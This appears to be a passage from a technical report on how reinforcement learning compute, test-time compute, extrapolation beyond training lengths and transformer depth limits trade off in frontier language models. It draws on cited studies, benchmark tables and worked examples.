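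The result is very sensitive to the first step. At Jones's main rate for Hex, 100 times the training compute is equivalent to only about 225 times the test-time compute, which lowers the final factor to about 50,000. There is also no strong reason to expect a rate from Hex to hold for language models.

Low information per reward doesn't fully explain the shallow slope. If each token of reinforcement learning gave the model a ten-thousandth as much information as a token of pretraining, the curve would move four orders of magnitude to the right and keep its slope. The curve flattens only if the information per FLOP keeps falling during training, which happens when attempts get longer. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many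 attempts. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with attempts of fixed length.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that his slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers, and that better training methods can make the reinforcement learning curve much steeper. If the slope for reinforcement learning doubled while the slope for inference stayed the same, the two kinds of compute would trade one for one.

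Epoch AI also argues that answers do not stay expensive for long. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year, although benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small models responsible for much of that fall. This trend lowers the cost of existing abilities, while Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of new ones.

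### Controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning scaling with published methods and compute figures. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. The share of correct attempts followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

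C is the reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B = 2, close to the value Khatri's group reports for its best method, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 4 times the compute. If accuracy on the o1 chart followed the same formula from 0 to 100%, Ord's factor of 10,000 would correspond to a B of only 0.3. The two values aren't directly comparable, because Khatri's group measured progress towards a ceiling of about 61% for one small model on one set of problems. A single run can improve steeply and then stop, while OpenAI's longer trend may include changes in method, data and model.

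To test whether the curves could predict larger runs, the group fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The group excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from its fits, when progress was less regular.

Different methods had different ceilings. In one early comparison, calculating the model's final output probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a developer that picks a method based on small experiments can waste a large budget.

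Longer attempts had the same effect. When the group raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Reaching that better performance takes more compute in training and longer answers in use, so training compute and test-time compute depend on each other here.

More pretraining can also reduce the need for reinforcement learning. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Khatri's group changed the model's size without systematically varying its pretraining, so the result doesn't show how much reinforcement learning a given amount of pretraining can generally replace.

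### Budgets for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning at first added little to the compute used in training. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for its pretraining. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Ord shows why these increases add little to total training compute at first. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were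 close to doing so.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* similarly forecast that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

Developers can also free up compute for reinforcement learning by pretraining a smaller model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a September 2025 analysis which found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on later training stages with a smaller model. A smaller model also needs less compute for each attempt, both in reinforcement learning and in use.

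The share of reinforcement learning in the newest models is uncertain, because the spending totals for 2026 don't separate it from pretraining.

### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have given the same benefit as reasoning training. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-curve relating score to pretraining compute for older models from one company. It then found the amount of compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the pretraining compute of the model's ordinary version. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain.

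On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as the curve predicted for a model with about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks, the estimates of this multiple for OpenAI and Anthropic models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

This gain includes the benefit of longer answers. Epoch AI tried to separate that benefit from the effect of reasoning training using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and attributed about half the gain to training and half to extended thinking. Because the two gains multiply, a total gain of 10x splits into about 3.2x for each.

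Epoch AI's split probably overstates the contribution of training. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so part of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking increased the length by another 10 to 20 times. Ord concluded from a different comparison that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. But an ordinary model can't get the same benefit simply by writing more, so the gain from longer answers still depends on training.

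The estimate is also rough because it rests on few models and ignores other improvements in training methods between the older and newer models, which Epoch AI thinks may have made the gain look too small. The gain varies by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where someone took a photograph or at writing fiction, perhaps because a program can't easily check a story, or because developers put less effort into such tasks.

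### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both could make many attempts.

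The pass@k formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. After training, it has a 60% chance on 80% of the problems but never solves the rest, because it no longer generates the approaches they need. Its success rate with one attempt rises from 1% to 48%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained model solves only 80%.

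Results from longer training suggest the opposite. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. It found solution strategies absent from the base model. The study used several techniques to keep the model's answers varied, which may have prevented the kind of loss in the example above.

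The results can both be right, because pass@k depends on how long the task is. If a problem has only a few steps, a base model may find the solution by chance within a few hundred attempts, and if the answer is short, it may also guess correctly. On a task that requires 100 correct steps, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 170. Before training, the model could already do every step, but it would not have completed the task in any practical number of attempts. It would also have had to learn that reliability on shorter tasks, since it would almost never have earned a reward on the full one.

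Training can save compute even where the base model catches up. Suppose the base model needs 256 attempts of 1,000 tokens each to match one 10,000-token answer from the trained model in the earlier example. The trained model then saves about 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per problem, which offsets the 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP used for its reinforcement learning after about 2.6 million problems. The base model also needs a verifier to pick out its one correct answer, whereas the trained model needs a verifier only during training.

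## Thinking longer than in training

Reinforcement learning on long attempts takes a lot of compute, so a developer would rather train on short ones and rely on compute extrapolation, which is a model's ability to keep improving as it thinks longer than it did in training. If a model can't extrapolate, the length of its training attempts limits how much test-time compute is useful, and the developer has to train on longer attempts for longer thinking to help.

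### The ceiling and slope of extrapolation

Whether a model improves past its training maximum depends on how that maximum is defined. Tillman sets the maximum, N, so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training compute. He doesn't use the single longest attempt because a model learns little from one unusual task.

If a model trains on a million attempts of 10,000 tokens and 50 attempts of a million tokens, the long attempts use about 0.5% of the compute, so N is 10,000 tokens. If there are 1,000 long attempts instead, they use about 9% of the compute and N rises to a million tokens, although only about one attempt in a thousand is long. In a small run, a single outlier can determine N. A task that uses 10,000 times the usual compute stays within 1% of the total only if the run includes at least 990,000 ordinary tasks.

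Tillman then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain past N divided by the gain expected from the trend below N. A slope of 1 means the trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute doesn't improve performance.

For example, a model with an N of 100,000 tokens might score 40% with 10,000 tokens and 50% with 100,000. If each tenfold increase kept adding 10 points, it would score 60% with 1 million tokens and 70% with 10 million. If it instead scores 57% and 60%, its slope is 0.7 at 1 million tokens, where it gains 7 of the predicted 10 points, and 0.5 at 10 million, where it gains 10 of 20. If more tokens add nothing, its ceiling is 100, because 10 million tokens is 100 times N. The slope must eventually decline on a test like this, because a straight trend would pass 100%.

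When the slope is below 1, extrapolating saves training compute but uses more compute per task. The model in the example needs 10 million tokens to score 60%, while one trained on million-token attempts might need only 1 million. For the model in the earlier table of reinforcement learning compute, with 10¹¹ active parameters and 16 million attempts, moving from 100,000-token to million-token attempts takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Extrapolating instead adds 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per task, so it uses less compute overall until the model has done about 6 million such tasks.

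Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 didn't extrapolate, and that AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps just in some domains. R1 is a less clear case, because R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its token limit partway through training. The model may already have been able to use more tokens than DeepSeek had allowed.

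### Training a small model to extrapolate

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested ten open models for extrapolation. They collected 16 answers to each problem in the 2025 AIME, cut the answers off at various lengths and scored what remained. Scores rose little between 16,000 tokens and 32,000, which is about 1.5 to 2 times the models' training limits. A model can do badly on this test by thinking unproductively or by stopping too early, since a higher cutoff doesn't lengthen a finished answer.

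The group explains extrapolation with a simplified picture of a chain of thought, in which the model guesses an answer, checks it, and guesses again if it is wrong. This is repeated sampling inside one chain of thought, with the model as its own verifier. A model that can't recognise a correct answer gains nothing from further guesses and can improve only by making better ones.

To test this, the group trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and checking an equation is much easier than finding one. After training with limits of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model kept improving up to 8 to 16 times those limits. The other task was multiplying five-digit numbers, where checking an answer is about as hard as working it out, and 16 times the test-time compute raised accuracy by 2% at most.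 When the group first fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks, it did keep improving past its training limits. But those examples came from stronger models, so they may also have taught it to multiply better.

During training, updates from wrong attempts make the tokens in those attempts less likely, including the token that ends the answer, so the model more often carries on with another check. When the group removed these updates, the number of checks stopped growing and performance fell. Fine-tuning on correct examples lacks this effect, and the group expected it to produce less extrapolation. But among the ten open models, those trained with reinforcement learning did not extrapolate much better than a small DeepSeek model fine-tuned on R1's answers.

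The token limit in training also had to suit the problems. On easy mathematics problems, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens was the best when tested at 4,000 tokens, but it gained nothing when its test limit rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Even when tested at 16,000 tokens, a model trained with that limit did worse than one trained with a limit of 8,000, probably because learning from long attempts is noisier. A lower limit in training can therefore give better results with less compute, as long as the model has room to check its work and try again.

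The final recipe therefore used easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then harder ones with a limit of 16,000. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. With 32 attempts per problem, the gains shrank to 2 points on AIME and about 1 on HMMT. The trained model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit, and improved more than when the group made it continue by adding "Wait" to its answers. The *e3* abstract on the ICML website gives the extrapolation as 2.5 times the limit.

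Even a factor of two may be too high. Setlur and colleagues mention that Qwen3 models were originally post-trained with outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens, so the starting model had probably already been trained at that length. By Tillman's definition, N should include this earlier training too. The Countdown result is better evidence of a large extrapolation range, but it comes from one small model on a puzzle.

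### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Extra thinking can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on five tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail, and on some of them accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. The paper counted a fall only if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate as their reasoning got longer. Because the five tasks were designed to cause failures, the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

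Training can remove some of the accuracy losses caused by longer reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), the accuracy of a model that answers questions about sound collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning left it erratic. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer made accuracy rise with length, to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

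Newer models still sometimes abandon good answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to March 2026 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The models could submit repeatedly but weren't told how they had done, and they often replaced a correct answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, which requires repairs to real software, the models kept their correct answers. The main charts don't show this problem because they plot each run's best score so far, which can't fall.

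### Budget curves in 2026

McFadyen's group, most of whom work at AISI, measured how the scores of frontier models rise with token budgets far larger than usual. The models could submit many answers in a run, and the group tested them with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. It did up to five runs per task in each condition. The table combines the two conditions where both exist. A curve counts as still rising if its final slope is at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough.

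| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | one or two of six |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
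| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some of six |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| 71 hacking exercises | no figure | 50 million | no figure | all ten |
| The Last Ones (a simulated cyberattack) | no figure | 100 million | no figure | three of five |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token budgets were already large. According to The Decoder, success on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. About 8% of the cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens.

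Newer models can generally benefit from larger token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than their successors. MIRI found that performance levels off in every release period, but at larger token budgets over time. It found no consistent change in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the progress between generations to solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, rather than to needing fewer tokens.

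These results fit Setlur's explanation, because extra compute helped most where the models could check their work by running code or trying an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 when they weren't. On HealthBench, nearly every run ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, with most of its token budget unused.

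### Why outsiders can't confirm extrapolation

AI companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training, so a rising curve doesn't prove compute extrapolation. Suppose a model improves up to 10 million tokens per task. If it used up to 100,000 tokens per task in training, it has extrapolated at least a hundredfold, but if it used up to 10 million, it hasn't extrapolated at all.

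AISI's token budgets include what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that calls the model 100 times, reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time, uses about 10 million tokens but writes only 100,000. Comparing that total with the length of a chain of thought in training would greatly exaggerate how much longer the model is thinking than it did in training.

A higher score with a larger budget may also come from completing longer tasks rather than from thinking more about the same task. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two effects. A task that is twice as long may take twice the compute, as it would take a person twice the time. Beyond some length, a model may need disproportionately more compute to succeed, and at that point it is trading compute for ability. The post illustrates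 this with invented data, so the relationship between task length and compute is a hypothesis.

AISI's figures don't show which effect dominates. Human time grows sixtyfold between one-minute and one-hour tasks, while the agents' tokens grow roughly a thousandfold. This looks like the second effect, but rereading could produce a similar pattern. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of steps.

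A company could settle the question by publishing the distribution of compute per task in training alongside the budget curve. Outsiders can test open models more directly by training them with known limits, as Setlur's group did, but only if they also know the limits used in earlier training.

### Summaries and teams

A system can work on a task for longer than any attempt in training, even if no single call to the model is unusually long. In AISI's tests, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part. A run could therefore use 30 million tokens while each call stayed within the model's context window of at least 200,000 tokens. The summaries also limit the compute needed for attention, but the model can no longer consult details they leave out.

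Splitting a token budget among several independent runs of a model also keeps each run short. McFadyen's group split a fixed number of tokens among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. On TerminalBench, splitting helped only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because each run needed enough tokens to make progress.

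A team of agents can divide a task and share results, unlike independent runs, which are just repeated sampling. Tillman treats the number of agents as having its own training maximum, like the number of loops in a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly. A team extrapolates if it keeps improving with more agents than it had in training. He expects better context management and larger teams to raise both the ceiling and the slope. But his definition of compute extrapolation requires the system to use the same method during and after training, so a gain from summaries or teamwork that a developer adds only after training wouldn't count, even if it let the system work far longer.

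## How much computation one forward pass can hold

A model produces each token with a forward pass through a fixed number of layers, whether the system writes one long chain of thought or divides its tokens among several agents. The more the model can compute in one pass, the fewer tokens it has to write. If training could fit a whole computation into a single pass, the model would need no chain of thought for it.

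### Following pointers through a table

Suppose a prompt contains a table of 1,000 numbered rows, each holding the number of another row. The task is to start at row 1, go to the row listed there, and repeat this 1,024 times. An attention layer can do one lookup by finding the row that matches the current number and copying its contents. The next lookup needs that result, so it has to happen in the next layer.

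Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from attention layers. A transformer with L layers can follow at most about L pointers this way in one pass, however wide it is. If it writes down each row number it reaches, the next pass can start from there. Writing T tokens allows about L × T steps that each depend on the one before. For this task, 1,024 tokens are enough even if each pass does only one lookup.

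Extra width can sometimes reduce the number of stages a task needs. In pointer doubling, the network first computes where each of the 1,000 rows leads after two steps, handling all the rows at once. Repeating this on the new table gives the destinations after four steps, then eight, and so on, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. This takes 10,000 lookups instead of 1,024, but only the ten rounds have to happen in sequence, so they could fit into one pass of an 80-layer model.

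Cutting the number of stages further can take far more computation. A network could use only a few stages by checking every possible route at once and keeping the one that agrees with the table. But even for ten steps through 1,000 rows, it would have to check 10³⁰ routes.

### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. It represents a parallel computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n. The number of gates may grow with n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n³. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

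A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains the proof. Researchers build a small fixed-depth circuit for each operation in a layer, then connect the circuits for all L layers. Because L doesn't grow with the input, the whole circuit also has a fixed depth. It needs majority gates because attention can average over all n positions.

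The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in digits, grows only as the logarithm of n, which is enough to record a position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) showed that the limit also holds at precisions far higher than those used in practice. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) argues that any model designed for training at massive scale probably has a similar limit, because such training favours networks that process their whole input in a few parallel stages.

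The theorem is about what happens as problems grow, so it doesn't determine whether a particular model can solve a problem of a particular size. An 80-layer model may well follow ten pointers. But if pointer following lies outside TC⁰, no fixed number of layers is enough for tables and routes of every size.

### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how these limits change when a transformer writes tokens before it answers. The table shows what transformers can compute with different numbers of these tokens.

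| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

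A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. For example, such a machine can track the order of five cups while someone swaps them.

The table's limit for log n tokens draws on work by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024), which Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise, and is tighter than Merrill and Sabharwal's. Log n tokens add little because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. With two symbols to choose from, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens, but about 10³⁰¹ chains of 1,000 tokens.

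Merrill and Sabharwal showed what longer chains can do by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position. It then copies the symbol from the last token that recorded a write there, since that is the symbol the machine reads next. A computation of t steps therefore takes about t tokens.

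These constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. A polynomial number of tokens can be far too many to generate in practice. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and training may fail to find them.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that there is no length beyond which longer chains stop adding power. For any reasonable chain length r that is at least the input length n, some problems need more than about r tokens but can be solved with slightly more, such as r^1.01. The result doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

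### Which conclusions depend on conjectures

Researchers have proved general limits on transformers, but showing that a particular problem exceeds those limits is much harder, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the set of all problems solvable in polynomial time. If the two were equal, a fixed-depth transformer might be able to solve any such problem in one pass.

| Claim | Unproven assumption it needs |
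|---|---|
| Transformers with fixed depth and limited precision solve only problems in TC⁰ | None |
| Chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | None |
| Longer chains can solve more problems, once chains are at least as long as the input | None |
| One pass can't simulate every finite-state machine | TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the problems solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth with two inputs per gate |
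| One pass can't follow pointers through tables of every size | TC⁰ doesn't contain L, the problems solvable with a working memory that grows only as log n |
| Some polynomial-time problems need long sequences of steps | Circuits of polynomial size and low depth can't solve every polynomial-time problem |

Pointer following is in L because it needs memory only for the current row number and a step count. It is also one of the hardest problems in L, so if TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain all of L. Most complexity theorists believe the assumptions in the table.

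### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if polynomial-size circuits can solve it only if their depth grows faster than every power of log n. Following pointers for k steps is not inherently serial, because pointer doubling takes only about log k rounds. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems are often inherently serial, so progress on them requires more sequential computation as well as more total computation.

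Simulation gives clear examples of computation that generally has to be done in order. A short formula gives the position of one ball bouncing in a box at any later time. With five balls, each collision depends on earlier ones, so a program generally has to work through them in sequence. In Rule 110, a row of black and white cells changes according to eight simple rules that can imitate any computer. A quick way to predict the row many steps later would therefore be a shortcut for every computation.

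Liu's group points out that a math word problem can be written as a graph of calculations, each depending on earlier results. Evaluating such graphs is inherently serial in general, if the last assumption in the table holds.

Their experimental evidence is less direct:

- On a simulated humanoid robot, a control network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 4,096. The deeper network had roughly 1/128 as many weights. Deeper networks may also be better for reasons other than the number of sequential steps, such as learning more easily.
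- On four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of thought beat majority votes over shorter ones with the same number of tokens. But voting is a weak use of parallel computation because it can't pick out a rare correct answer.
- They also cite the Hex results, but a larger tree search adds total computation as well as sequential steps, so these results don't separate the two.

They also proved that running a network many times in sequence doesn't always add serial depth. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, settle close to their final output after a limited number of steps. If the network that removes the noise has a fixed depth, the whole process stays within TC⁰ even with unlimited steps. The proof doesn't apply if the complexity of the output grows with the problem.

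One objection is that machine learning often succeeds by finding shortcuts. In a companion essay to the paper, Liu and colleagues accept this but reply that every task has only so many shortcuts, and any computation that remains after using them all has to be serial. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't help estimate how much serial computation remains in a real task.

The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while real cases may be short or allow a good approximation. For instance, predicting the temperature of a room doesn't require the serial computation needed to predict the position of every particle in it. Math word problems can likewise require arbitrarily long calculations in principle, but those in GSM1k, a grade-school benchmark, are evidently short enough for one pass. In a September 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of them correctly without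 writing any reasoning.

### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which many short attempts can't efficiently replace one long attempt. The model receives a list of links that form two separate networks of points and must say which of two endpoints connects to a given starting point.

Assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain L, majority votes over polynomially many chains of a fixed length provably do hardly better than guessing on large networks. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the task. The votes fall short because a transformer that writes a fixed number of tokens stays within TC⁰, and voting adds only another layer of majority gates.

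A simplified model for longer chains assumes that each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the networks are two paths of length 100, 99 steps are enough to find the answer. With 49 steps or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 50%, so taking more votes does not help. This version does not depend on a complexity conjecture, but it assumes that a transformer explores a network in this way. A model that follows several links in one pass would need fewer written steps.

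The group tested the idea by training small four-layer transformers to find routes through networks with dead ends and detours. Some models trained on examples that showed only the shortest route, and others on examples that showed the full search, including the points visited before finding the way. On the largest networks, the search-trained model always found a valid route, while the model trained on shortest routes succeeded 0.0% of the time.

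The shortest-route model couldn't compute far enough ahead to tell good turns from bad ones, so it effectively guessed at each junction. With five sections, the chance of guessing every turn correctly is 1 in 3 × 4⁴, or 1 in 768. Even 768 attempts would find the shortest route only 63% of the time. A full search visits at most about three times as many points as the shortest route contains, so writing out the search in one long chain takes far fewer tokens than generating hundreds of short chains.

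Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on another version of the task. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their approach. Running more chains helped only after that point. Once the chains were long enough, lengthening them further gave diminishing returns, and running more of them became the better use of compute.

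Reasoning can have a minimum useful length, but longer attempts aren't always more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers to the same question and found that the shortest was usually more accurate than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks, while the longest was less accurate than a random one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on some AIME problems, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning, peaked and then fell. A model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to recover, so these comparisons don't show that cutting a long attempt short would improve it.

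### Answers without written reasoning

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested how well Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. He assembled a new collection because the model immediately solved 80 to 90% of the problems in some older sets, regardless of difficulty, which suggested that it had memorised them.

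Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the new problems. When the prompt stated each problem five times, it solved about half of those that would take a person three to four minutes. This puts its 50% time horizon, the human solving time at which a model succeeds half the time, at about 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human solving times, based on a typical student who had qualified for the AIME.

Stating each problem five times raised the overall score from 45% to 51%. Adding meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, had the same effect. Dots and nonsense text worked almost as well. Filler tokens add no serial depth, because the model doesn't choose them, so it can't use them to pass results back to its first layer. But they give it more positions for parallel computation, which a method like pointer doubling needs. Repeating the problem may also help because the model can use only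 earlier text when it processes a token, and in the second copy that text includes the whole problem.

The gain from repeats was equivalent to a time horizon about 1.3 times longer. Older models such as GPT-4 gained almost nothing. Filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic from 53% to 32%, but repeating the problem raised it to 68%. Greenblatt couldn't rule out that the extra tokens help only with arithmetic, which many of his problems required.

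*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, extended these measurements to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, knowledge and other areas. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise its results for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Some of the human completion times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times.

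GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes (95% confidence interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes). Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (interval from 167 to 691 days). In an earlier study of software tasks, where models could write out their reasoning, horizons doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward's group concludes that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

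The group also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and the group recorded the fewest reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. GPT-5.5 could immediately answer half the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This token horizon doubled every 437 days.

Training can therefore replace some written reasoning, but the 1,500 tokens aren't enough to calculate how much training compute replaces a given amount of test-time compute. That would also require each model's training compute and compute per token. Many reasoning tokens repeat earlier points or explain the approach, so the 1,500 tokens don't correspond to 1,500 dependent steps either.

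GPT-6 Astra then did much better than the trend had predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports results on 37 of the benchmarks, with about 29,000 questions. The model used no hidden reasoning tokens.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
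| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The post estimates Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, leaving too few hard questions to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the short-answer benchmarks directly gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail all of them, reduced this to 19 minutes. Varying the number and length of these tasks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. AISI separately estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

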